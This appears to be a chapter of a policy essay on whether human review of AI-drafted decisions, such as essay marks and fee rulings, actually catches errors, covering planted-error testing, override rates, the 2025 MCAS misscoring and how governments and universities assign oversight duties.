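The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. The institution takes old cases with known answers, prepares wrong drafts for them and mixes these into the reviewers' ordinary work, with safeguards so that none takes effect. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by digitally adding weapons to scans of real bags.

Exam markers already work under a version of this test. On Rhode Island's school tests, senior staff choose papers with known scores, which make up 5% of each human marker's workload, according to the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report*. The markers can't tell these papers from the rest. If a marker's results are unsatisfactory, the contractor voids their scores, and a marker who doesn't improve has to stop marking that question. These markers work from scratch, so a university would have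 to adapt the method for lecturers who see an AI draft first.

The planted errors should include omissions and misapplied rules. The workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures were much better at spotting garbled numbers than other errors, so a test of only typing mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

Testing should also continue after the first few weeks, because an early trial would miss a later decline in how well staff notice errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers. When the guidance later went wrong, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola, a social psychologist, wants public bodies to test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly.

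A small test can show whether a review works or is a formality, but it can't rank individual reviewers. If a team catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. A reviewer who is given five of those errors and misses three may just have been unlucky.

### Why the override rate proves little

Many institutions will find the override rate easier to collect, because the software records it automatically. But offices with the same override rate can end up with very different numbers of errors. Suppose two offices each have 10,000 drafts, of which 500 are wrong, and each overrides 400, a rate of 4%. In the first office, all 400 are wrong and the reviewers correct them, so 100 errors remain. In the second, the reviewers choose the 400 at random, so about 20 are wrong and 380 are right. If they correct the wrong drafts but make every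 right one wrong, the office ends up with about 860 errors, compared with 500 if no one had reviewed the drafts.

A rate close to zero is just as ambiguous, since the tool may be excellent or nobody may be reading the files. To find out which, the institution needs experts to decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft or what the reviewer did. It can then use their answers to count the errors reviewers caught, the errors they missed, and the good drafts they made worse.

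The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 6% to 1% in a term while the tool and the mix of cases stay the same, the reviewers' behaviour has probably changed.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that better measurement would fix most oversight policies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence shows people can't reliably do what the policies require, and regards overrides as poor evidence that they can.

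Green's second criticism is that these policies do harm by making flawed systems acceptable. When critics object to a tool that makes mistakes, an agency can reply that a person will make every final decision. That satisfies the policy, so the agency can adopt the tool without fixing it. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms", in a passage that *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes. The title refers to using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safe, much as greenwashing makes companies look environmentally friendly.

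The disclaimer on Kémy Adé's refusal letter fits this account because it presented an officer's check as reassurance, yet the letter was plainly wrong.

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool. A university that followed this model would test whether officers catch errors planted in its fee tool's output before buying the tool. If they missed most of the errors, the university could not present their sign-off as a safeguard.

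This is a strong argument against assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't show that reviewers achieve nothing. The court reviewers who checked default judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes. An imperfect review can catch many of a poor tool's errors, but Green's worry about legitimacy is also most serious in these cases, because the review makes it easier for the institution to keep a tool it should have rejected.

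Officials who work without AI tools also make mistakes, and few agencies have measured how many. An agency that rejects a tool because its oversight is unproven therefore usually falls back on a process that is also untested.

Public approval of every use of AI is unrealistic because there are too many. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Public approval might be manageable for those 445, but it would still miss tools that nobody formally adopts, such as the general assistant that the council in the data-sharing case acquired with its office software.

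None of these objections answers Green's point about the burden of proof. If an institution tells people that human review protects them, it should have evidence that the review works. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his observation that overseers are often on a tight schedule and have many cases to review. Giving them more time would use up the time the institution hoped to save.

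### The efficiency dilemma

That conflict between careful review and saving time doesn't depend on how good reviewers are. It can be set out like this:

1. To know whether a draft is right, a reviewer has to think the case through again.
2. If the reviewer thinks the case through again, the institution saves no time.
3. The institution adopted the tool to save time.
4. So the institution must give up either real review or its reason for having the tool.

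This generalizes Matthias's objection that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check everything it did. Each premise is partly true.

Premise 2 is exaggerated, because deciding a case also involves typing. In an invented example, an admissions officer takes 25 minutes to read a fee file and apply the policy, and another 10 to write the letter. A thousand files take about 583 hours. If the tool writes the letters and the officer still reads every file, the work takes about 417 hours, a saving of 29%, which is worth having but probably much less than the supplier promised.

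Premise 3 isn't always true either. In the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), the state's education commissioner gave other reasons for having a computer score pupils' essays: schools and parents would get results sooner, and the same algorithm would apply to every essay. An institution that mainly wants consistency can keep all its human markers and use AI as an extra check on them. This costs more than human marking alone, but it avoids the dilemma.

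### When checking is cheaper than deciding

Premise 1 fails whenever a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. An exam timetable is hard to construct, but anyone with a list of each student's exams can check it for clashes. An information officer might take an hour to find the provision that allows a council to share tenants' names, but if the draft cites a section, looking it up takes two minutes.

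How much work a draft saves the reviewer depends on what it asserts. The reviewer can look up something the draft says is in the file, but has to search everywhere to confirm that something is absent. If the fee tool proposes home status because of the employer's letter on page 31, the officer can open that page and compare the letter with the policy. But if the tool proposes refusal because nothing excuses the family's absence, the officer has to read all forty pages to be sure. Similarly, with the legal advice, the officer can quickly confirm that one section permits the transfer, but not that no other section forbids it.

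An admissions office could organise its reviews around this difference. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 drafts grant home status and 400 refuse it. If officers spend five minutes confirming each grant and 25 minutes reading the whole file behind each refusal, the work takes about 217 hours, a saving of 63%. Officers would wrongly grant home status to some applicants because they would not see contrary evidence elsewhere in the file. The university would bear the cost of those errors and might reasonably accept it in return for reading every refusal properly, but an agency that issues visas might not accept the same kind of error.

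A mark of 58 reflects the whole essay, so a lecturer who reads only the passages quoted in the AI's draft cannot tell whether the mark is fair. The conflict between saving time and checking properly is therefore worst in marking, where many universities have promised that an academic will make the judgement.

Caputo's proposals suggest that agencies could evaluate the AI system instead of reviewing every decision. He wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency can often reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. He would also require a new process when a software update effectively changes the rule the tool applies.

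A university may know from an audit that 3% of the tool's refusals are mistaken without knowing whether a particular applicant's refusal is one of them. It can use that figure to decide whether to keep the tool, but it still needs some way to find and correct the individual mistakes.

### Five ways to combine people and AI

Most institutions will end up between checking every decision and checking only the system. In Ofqual's working paper, Williamson sets out five ways to combine AI and human marking. These would also work for other kinds of decision, with some changes.

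| Design | How it works | Difficulties that Williamson notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample check | AI marks everything and a person checks some of it | The exam board must prove that the marks are valid and unbiased, with no agreed standard of proof |
| Full review | AI marks everything and a person reviews all of it | No efficiency gain; anchoring or uncritical review |
| Parallel marking | AI and a person mark separately, and large differences go to a reviewer | The reviewer must be able to weigh both marks; some groups of students may be flagged more often |
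| Flagging | AI marks most work and people mark the cases that the system flags | Students get different kinds of marker; the flagging itself needs monitoring |
| Split criteria | AI marks some criteria and a person marks others | The two may reward the same quality twice |

Checking a sample can save the most time, but the exam board has to decide what to do if it finds a bad mark. Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark everything if nobody can explain the mark. If there is an explanation, the board can re-mark only the affected scripts, but it will have assessed those students slightly differently from everyone else. A university should settle this before the results are due, because afterwards it will be under pressure to call any bad mark a one-off.

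Most people imagine full review when they hear that a human is in the loop, but it does badly in Williamson's comparison. It costs at least as much as ordinary marking, and more if each disagreement goes to a second marker, as Williamson recommends. Williamson still sees value in it for research, because it would produce a lot of data about where people and the system disagree.

Parallel marking avoids anchoring because the person commits to a mark before seeing the AI's. It saves money only if the AI replaces a second human marker. Massachusetts uses it for essays by grade 10 pupils, who are about 16. A computer and a person each score every essay, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department (DESE). The weakness of parallel marking is that nobody investigates an essay when the person and the computer make the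 same mistake.

New Zealand's national writing test uses flagging. In the first round of 2025, a commercial engine did the scoring, and people marked the work of students close to the pass mark. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority reports that its markers handled 20,128 responses, equal to over 36% of the number of students who submitted one. People therefore mark the work where a one-point error is most likely to change a result. This method is less likely to catch a good script that the engine mistakenly scores very low, because that score isn't close to the pass mark.

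The same test illustrates the problem with splitting the criteria. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, compared human marks with those of an engine NZQA has built for itself. The human marks for content, language and structure correlated moderately with one another (0.53 to 0.60), while the engine's correlated much more strongly (0.81 to 0.83). The engine's mark for language may therefore already reflect the quality of the content. If a person then marked the content separately, a student with good ideas could get credit for them twice.

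An admissions office could use parallel review on a sample of its fee rulings. Officers would decide 200 cases a year from the file alone, while the tool drafted rulings on the same cases separately. This would take about two weeks of one person's time and give the office the independent rulings it needs to interpret its override rate.

### The essays that Massachusetts misscored

In 2025, the computer that scores essays for the MCAS, Massachusetts's school tests, scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays incorrectly. People had also marked 10% of the essays as a check, but it was a teacher who found the problem.

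Unlike a chatbot, the engine learns to score each question from thousands of essays that people have already scored. The state had prepared for it with some care. By January 2019 it had used an automated engine to rescore close to 400,000 responses from the previous year's tests, and the commissioner reported to the board that the engine had met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures. That is close to the evidence Green would want before adoption, but it concerned the engine's accuracy, not how well people oversaw it, and it couldn't have revealed a technical fault that arose six years later.

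Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* describes how the errors were found. In July the state sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to report anything odd. A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores didn't match their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of them. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, and she gave it six. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated, and the state had the affected essays rescored by early August. The department blamed a temporary technical issue without explaining further.

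The department also said the problem affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That is hard to reconcile with its other figures, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

The teacher met all the conditions for real review. They knew how to judge the writing, had the essays and scores together, had only a few essays to check, and could complain through an official channel that the state had invited schools to use.

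### Why a 10% check could miss it

The sample almost certainly contained plenty of evidence of the problem, although Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for tests with such high stakes. If people checked a random 10% of the essays, they marked about 75,000, and those should have included about 140 of the bad scores. Chance alone would rarely take that number below 118 or above 162.

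Among 75,000 scores, 140 bad ones are easy to miss. Markers often disagree by a point for ordinary reasons. Rhode Island's human markers qualify if they match the official score on 70% of a set of test papers and are never more than a point out. Suppose that the Massachusetts engine and the human markers also normally gave the same score 70% of the time. The fault would then have removed about 98 of 52,500 matches and lowered the agreement rate from 70% to 69.87%, a change too small for anyone watching that figure to notice.

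Checking 20% of the essays wouldn't have helped. It would have found about 280 bad scores among 150,000, and the agreement rate would have been the same. A rule requiring someone to investigate every gap of three points or more would have been more useful. It would have applied to the Lowell essay whose score went from zero to six.

New Zealand's review shows how well this can work. Dong and colleagues compared the engine's scores with human markers' scores on 37,469 essays. The scores matched about 80% of the time and were within a point of each other in more than 99% of cases, which is better agreement than two human markers usually achieve. The researchers still examined the six essays with the largest disagreements and found that part of each text had gone missing before it reached the engine. A reviewer who saw only the shortened text would probably have agreed with the engine's score.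 NZQA has since added checks meant to catch such cases and send them to people.

All this assumes that Massachusetts checked a random 10% of essays, but the official accounts differ. DESE describes the human score as a check on 10% of the essays the computer has scored. According to the Rhode Island report, Measurement Incorporated, the contractor that scores both states' essays in a single pool, sent people the 10% of essays for which the engine's confidence was lowest, and the human score became the official one.

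If Massachusetts did the same, the estimate of 140 no longer holds. An engine that gave all 1,400 essays wrong scores with high confidence would have sent none of them to a person. Human marking would have improved the scores of the doubtful essays but left the other 90% unchecked. A university that sends its lecturers only the essays its tool scores with low confidence would miss the same kind of error, so it should also send them a small random sample.

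### When review adds errors

Even a reviewer who reads everything will sometimes make a correct draft wrong. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of a tool's wrong drafts but spoil 1% of its correct ones. They improve the results overall only if the tool is wrong often enough.

| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Errors that reviewers miss | Right drafts that they spoil | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
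| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| 1.6% | 164 | 66 | 98 | 164 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 139 |

If 5% of drafts are wrong, review removes a net 205 errors per 10,000 drafts. If 1% are wrong, it adds a net 39, because reviewers correct 60 of the 100 wrong drafts but spoil 99 of the 9,900 right ones. Review breaks even at an error rate of *s* / (*c* + *s*), where *c* is the share of errors that reviewers correct and *s* is the share of right drafts that they spoil. Here *c* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.01, so the break-even rate is about 1.6%.

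A better tool reduces the benefit of review but not necessarily the time it takes. Reviewing 10,000 drafts at five minutes each takes 833 hours with either tool. With the worse tool, review removes about one error for every four hours spent, but with the better tool it makes the institution's decisions slightly worse.

The figures are illustrative, and changing them moves the break-even point a lot. In one of the experiments on AI advice, people who rejected a wrong suggestion often failed to find the right answer. If these reviewers spot 60% of the errors but correct only half of those, the break-even rate rises to 3.2%. Reviewers may also become less watchful as errors get rarer. If they caught only 30% of errors at the 1% error rate, they would leave 169 errors.

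Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. Suppose a wrong refusal costs an applicant thousands of pounds, while the errors that reviewers introduce mostly involve small sums and each do a fifth as much harm. At the 1% error rate, the harm after review would then equal about 60 wrong refusals, compared with 100 without review, so review would again be worthwhile.

Essay marking seems far from the point where human review does harm. In the OpRaise study, AI marks missed the official degree class so often that lecturers who read the essays should find plenty of real errors to correct. Review is more likely to do harm in routine rulings under clear rules, where a good tool may already be more accurate than a tired officer.

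An institution can also reduce the number of good drafts that reviewers spoil by having a second person check every proposed change. Suppose this person approves 90% of the good changes and blocks 80% of the bad ones. At the 1% error rate, total errors fall from 139 to about 66, and the second person has to check only 159 drafts. That person should do the extra work, not the reviewer who objected. Otherwise the institution penalizes reviewers for objecting, and they may stop doing so.

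### What sign-off is for when the AI errs less

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments in which people and AI worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI wasn't.

Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that doesn't quite follow, because the review compared each combination with the better partner, not with an older system. An office that switches to a more accurate tool may still make fewer mistakes than before, even if its reviewers now make the results worse than the tool's own. In the table above, the office with the better tool has 139 errors after review, and the office with the worse one has 295. But the office with the better tool would have only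 100 if its reviewers approved everything.

Even when the tool is more accurate overall, a reviewer may be better at some parts of the job. A person can check that the tool received the complete file, that the letter is addressed to the right applicant and that the duties in a refusal are ones the applicant claimed. These checks are quick and would have caught the New Zealand essays and probably Adé's letter. The reviewer might also know something that isn't in the file. An institution could ask for these checks and stop asking reviewers to second-guess rulings that the tool gets right more often than they do.

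There are other reasons to keep a signature, even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the tool. The law may require an authorised official to make the decision, and the person affected may want somebody who can answer questions about it. But the sign-off should then record what the reviewer did, such as "I confirmed that the tool had the complete file and that the letter matches its ruling" or "I read the essay and would have given it this mark". If it records only "approved", the institution can imply that the reviewer read the essay when they only checked the name at the top.

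A tool's lead over its reviewers may also grow because the reviewers get worse. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of having people mark less. An officer who has approved drafts for five years may no longer be able to decide a difficult case without one, and a new officer may never learn how. Having staff decide some cases without a draft would maintain those skills, and comparing their decisions with the tool's would show whether the tool was still more accurate.

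## Dividing duties among supplier, institution, manager and reviewer

A reviewer needs time, the whole file and permission to refuse a draft, but other people usually control all three. The admissions officer in the fee case didn't choose the tool, set the target of one file a minute or decide that the screen would show only a summary and a letter. If those choices turn the review into a formality, the people who made them should answer for them. Holding them to account is much easier if the institution has settled beforehand who makes each choice.

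### Seven duties around the review

Someone has to approve a particular tool for a particular task in a particular kind of decision. Someone has to test the tool on past cases before staff rely on it, train the reviewers, and decide how many drafts each reviewer gets and how long they have for each. Once the tool is running, someone has to monitor its errors, stop it if there are too many, and correct past cases by finding and reopening the decisions that a fault affected, including decisions about people who never complained.

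Approving a tool is different from approving a use, because the same software can do both harmless and risky work. USU, an American university, states in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, "Approval of a tool does not authorize every use". This rule fits the council in the data-sharing case, where the IT team approved a general assistant as office software but nobody approved it as a source of legal advice.

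Setting the reviewer's workload is the easiest duty to overlook. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some looked for points that the AI shouldn't have awarded, some focused on borderline cases, and some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

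Each approach protects different students. A reviewer who looks only for undeserved points, for example, won't help a student the AI marked too harshly. The workshops were small and didn't measure which approach caught the most errors, but they show that reviewers without enough time will set their own priorities. Participants wanted to understand their role and responsibilities clearly, and a manager has to explain them.

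### How governments assign the duties

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts most of the duties on one senior official. This is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, unless the head of the department names someone else. The official must complete an impact assessment, arrange tests for bias, monitor the outcomes and train staff. The assessment is a scored questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines how strict the other requirements are.

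| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects on people | Brief and reversible | Short-term and probably reversible | Ongoing and hard to reverse | Permanent |
| Experts who must review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | Only a person | Only a person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
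| Who approves the system | No special approval | No special approval | The head of the department | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The table follows the directive's 2023 text. The secretariat updated the directive in 2025, as IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* reported. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* keeps the four levels and the same minimum numbers of reviewers.

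The experts need at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent, and have to disclose any conflict of interest, which can include payment for the review. Their report goes to the assistant deputy minister, who considers it before the launch. The guide doesn't give the experts a veto, but the department has to publish their review or a plain-language summary before it uses the system, which makes it hard for an official to ignore a serious warning unnoticed.

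American federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB still listed the memorandum in mid-2026 without a replacement. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect, for example on someone's access to education or public services. Adding human oversight doesn't automatically take a system out of this category.

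Before using such a system, the agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who took no part in developing the system then comments on the assessment, and an official must receive those comments and sign to accept the risk. The agency then has to train operators, monitor performance, give affected people access to human review and stop using AI that doesn't meet the requirements. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement but cannot delegate that power.

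Having an official sign to accept the risk is a better use of a signature than having an admissions officer sign each refusal letter. The official signs once, after seeing test results and an independent opinion, and has the authority to say no, while the admissions officer signs 400 times a day with only a summary to go on.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with the AI risk management requirements. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them about their compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its risk practices for 90 high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Several agencies hadn't finished. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at a national laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.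 In August the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Some of these classifications may be right, since an assistant that tidies up emails is not a principal basis for a decision. But the test leaves plenty of room for argument about AI drafts. An agency with a tool like the one in the fee case could argue that the officer's judgement was the principal basis for the refusal and the summary was only background. Canada's directive avoids this argument because it covers summaries that help an officer decide, however much they contribute.

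The second version of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, in force since December 2025, divides accountability between two roles. An accountable official answers for how the agency applies the policy, and each use the policy covers has its own accountable owner. The owner is closer to the work, and the official can see whether any use in the agency lacks an owner.

Britain relies more on guidance. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) sets out ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages, but councils mostly have to work out for themselves who should do what. Some are poorly equipped to do this. A participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues cited official figures showing that only 2% of local public-sector staff have a background in digital data or technology, compared with 6% across the public sector. Participants also described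 a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing AI lacks the authority or ability to do it.

Neither the 2023 Canadian text nor M-25-21 makes anyone specifically responsible for how much time reviewers get. Neither clearly requires an agency that discovers a fault to reopen its past decisions. Both provide for individual appeals, but people who don't know that a fault affected their case have little reason to appeal.

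### The right human in a university

Few British universities have gone into this much detail. The Centre for AI in Education's *Universities Tell Students How to Use AI* (2025), from Loughborough University, describes an analysis of staff guidance at 16 British universities. One kept AI out of marking and feedback, and four allowed it under conditions such as prior approval or human review. Eight offered principles for designing assessments without detailed rules on marking, and three were silent or ambiguous.

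The analysis used a model called right-human-in-the-loop, which requires the right person to keep authority at the right decision point. For each step in an assessment, the university should specify what the AI may contribute, who checks it, who decides and who is accountable if something goes wrong. For example, an academic approves the task and the rubric before students see them, and a marker decides the final mark.

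The model is better than asking whether a human is involved somewhere, but it also needs to cover decisions made outside the assessment steps. In the essay case, the learning-technology team decides whether lecturers see the tool's mark first, and the head of department decides how many essays each lecturer marks. Both choices affect the mark, and the lecturer isn't the right person to answer for either.

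Jisc, the digital agency for British universities and colleges, launched a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback in 2025. According to Jisc's *Ethics, in Principle and Practice*, participants agreed that educators must remain "ultimately responsible and accountable". They also suggested that nobody should sign off a use of AI until there is a written explanation of why the institution wants it, who benefits, what the risks are and how staff will manage them.

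These proposals are compatible only if "ultimately" doesn't mean "solely". Whoever signs off the document accepts the listed risks on behalf of lecturers and students. If the document states that the tool marks the best essays too low, and the university uses it anyway without a remedy, it would be unfair to hold only the lecturers accountable for the low marks.

### What suppliers accept and what institutions can inspect

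The supplier knows most about how a tool works, but its standard contract may leave nearly all of the checking to the customer. For example, at the end of 2024, OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe required them to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The terms prohibited using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material impact on that person, including educational decisions. They also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater.

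Institutions usually buy under separate business terms, which they can try to negotiate. But a lecturer who marks essays through a personal account on terms like these is breaking them, so the university will have trouble blaming the supplier for a wrong mark.

English courts don't always enforce a cap on liability. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax. The council relied on the figure, set the tax too low and lost more than £1 million. The contract limited the supplier's liability to £100,000, but the High Court held that the limit was unreasonable, partly because the supplier had far more insurance than that. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages but didn't restore the limit. Courts have since been more reluctant to set aside limits when customers negotiated their own terms.

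A university would find it harder to win a similar case over an essay mark. The council could show that the software was defective because there was a correct number of taxpayers. A supplier that never promised to match human marks could reply that a mark of 58 was reasonable and that the contract required somebody to check it. The student whose degree suffered normally has no contract with the supplier.

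The institution could instead look for faults before they do harm, if it has the right to. Under the 2023 Canadian text, suppliers of proprietary software must deliver every released version to the department. The government also keeps the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside auditors. These terms work for a program on the department's own computers but are much harder to apply to a language model that runs on the supplier's servers and that the supplier regards as its most valuable secret.

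M-25-21 is more realistic about this. It requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test in another way, such as sending the system questions and observing the answers, or giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. The first method is better because the agency doesn't have to trust the supplier to run the test. It is also enough for most of what an institution needs to know. For example, an institution can run the fee file with and without the employer's letter even if it has no access to the model itself.

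Small buyers may struggle to get even basic cooperation from suppliers. One participant told Lyu and colleagues that councils were to some extent "at the mercy of vendors", who don't always act on feedback promptly. Lyu and colleagues cite a figure of more than £1 billion for Microsoft's contracts since 2018, nearly three times the next supplier's total. A council that dislikes Microsoft's terms has little influence over them and few other suppliers to choose from.

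A national government can demand more. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave American agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance with those principles in their contracts for language models and to give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. The principles concern truthfulness and political neutrality, not whether a refusal letter matches the case file, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. But a large buyer could also use its contracts to require notice of updates. British universities already negotiate many software licences together through Jisc, so they could ask for this the same way.

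### When the model changes after approval

A test covers the version that the institution tested. Biranchi Poudyal's November 2026 article in Internet Policy Review argues that some updates should also cancel the academic approval. For a feedback tool that starts proposing grades, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Academic approval covers a particular educational activity with particular safeguards.
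2. Feedback helps students learn, while grades represent achievement and often determine whether a student can progress, so they need separate approval.
3. An update can change the activity or weaken the safeguards, even if the lecturer still clicks "Confirm".
4. So after such an update, somebody with academic authority has to decide whether the approval still holds.

Poudyal would require a review when a tool moves from feedback to grading, when its role in misconduct decisions changes, or when a human steps in later than before. The officials in charge of assessment should decide, using evidence from technical and procurement staff, and students could help identify possible harm. The supplier's claim that the new version performs better wouldn't be enough, because the university has to justify the mark as a judgement of the student's learning.

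The EU AI Act has similar rules for AI systems themselves. Poudyal points out that an organisation takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for a supplier, if it changes the purpose of a lower-risk system so that the system becomes high-risk. A university that used a general assistant to determine grades could therefore legally become its provider once those rules apply.

The obvious objection to reviewing each new model is the time it takes. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review. If a supplier replaced its model four times a year and the university commissioned a review each time, the reviews would take four to twelve months a year. If each took three months, it would finish just as the next model arrived. The university would have to keep using an old version, if the supplier still offered one, or break its own rule.

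Poudyal's proposal avoids much of this burden because it covers only changes with consequences for students. The Government of Canada makes a similar distinction in its guide to the directive's scope. A department has to update its impact assessment if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies the system to a different group of people or uses it for another service. Security patches, routine maintenance and a move to different servers don't require this, and neither does retraining the model if it has no significant effect on what the system can do.

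But somebody has to find out whether the effect was significant. A new model can mark more harshly than the old one while its role stays the same, and that change would not meet any of Poudyal's three triggers. M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" more broadly, including changes in performance that make earlier evaluations misleading. An institution can apply that definition only if it tests the new version.

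A short test after every update would answer much of the cost objection. Suppose the university keeps 200 old essays and runs them through the old and new versions of the tool. If the difference between the two marks for an essay has a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the average difference is 4/√200, or about 0.28 marks, so an average shift of one mark would be easy to detect. Once the essays are ready, the test takes hours, and the university would need a full review only if the marks had shifted or the tool's role had changed.

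An average can still hide harm to a small group. If only 20 of the essays are first-class, the standard error for that group is 4/√20, or about 0.89, so the university could easily miss a one-mark fall for its best students. It should include more essays from the top and bottom of the range than a random sample would.

All this depends on knowing that the model has changed. The contract should require the supplier to give notice and to keep the old version available until the test is finished. A university that can't get such a term could run the test on a fixed schedule, but students might then receive marks from an untested model for several weeks.

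### The duties in the essay case

The table below assigns the seven duties for the essay with a drafted mark of 58, plus one duty each for the lecturer and the supplier. It is a proposal, and a university with different committees would fill in the second and fourth columns differently.

| Duty | Holder | Evidence kept | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the use | The dean responsible for assessment | Signed rationale that names the modules, the AI's task and the accepted risks | The university's academic board |
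| Test the tool | The learning-technology team, with an independent academic to check the results | Results on past essays, model version and standing instructions | The dean |
| Set the workload | The head of department | Essays per lecturer and minutes per essay | The dean; the appeal panel if a mark is in dispute |
| Train reviewers | The head of department | Results on practice essays with planted errors | The dean |
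| Monitor errors | An academic who doesn't run the tool | A sample of essays that lecturers marked without seeing the draft | The examination board and external examiner |
| Stop the tool | The dean, or the chair of the examination board in an emergency | Date, reason and list of affected modules | The academic board |
| Correct past marks | The examination board | List of marks by model version, re-marking results and letters to students | The appeal panel, then the OIA |
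| Judge the essay | The lecturer | Provisional mark or notes from before the lecturer saw the draft | The appeal panel, then the OIA |
| Give notice of changes | The supplier | Dated notices and version history | The university under the contract, then a court |

Suppose the student appeals and the lecturer admits to having skimmed the essay. If the panel has only the lecturer's signature, it can criticise the lecturer and order a re-mark. The workload record would also show that the head of department allowed ten minutes an essay, including feedback, because the supplier had promised to halve marking time. The lecturer should still have objected, but the panel would then have a reason to question the head of department and to worry about how every other essay in the module was marked.

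Suppose instead that the monitoring academic finds in February that a November update lowered marks by two on average. The lecturers can't correct this one essay at a time, because each sees only their own marks and many students won't appeal. The examination board can list every mark the new version drafted and start with the students just below a class boundary, but only if somebody recorded the model version with each mark.

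The evidence may disappear unless the university decides in advance to keep it. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that AI material can become an official record when an American agency relies on it to make a decision. However, some of these records count as "intermediary", and agencies may destroy them once they create the next version. A university that did the same could keep the final 58 and delete the draft that suggested it.

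### One owner or several

With a single named owner, everyone knows whom to ask. Canada's assistant deputy ministers are senior enough to find money for more reviewers or withdraw a bad tool, but may never have seen what a reviewer sees. M-25-21 requires agencies to enable trained officials to accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", where they are more likely to know the work. But a junior owner may find it hard to refuse a tool that the agency's leaders want. An owner who can't change the targets or suspend the tool would, like the reviewer, be a moral crumple zone.

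When duties are shared, each party answers for what it controls, but nobody may be responsible for the result. After the Maccabi ban, each organisation could plausibly argue that the decision belonged to someone else. People can also do their own parts well and the parts can still fit together badly. A testing team might report that 5% of drafts are wrong, which it considers acceptable because reviewers will have ten minutes for each draft. The head of department then reads that 95% are right and cuts the review time to three minutes. Neither decision is absurd, but nobody has checked whether they make sense together.

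British financial regulation offers a way to combine the two approaches. Since 2016 banks have had to assign particular responsibilities to named senior managers, who therefore know what they will have to answer for. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

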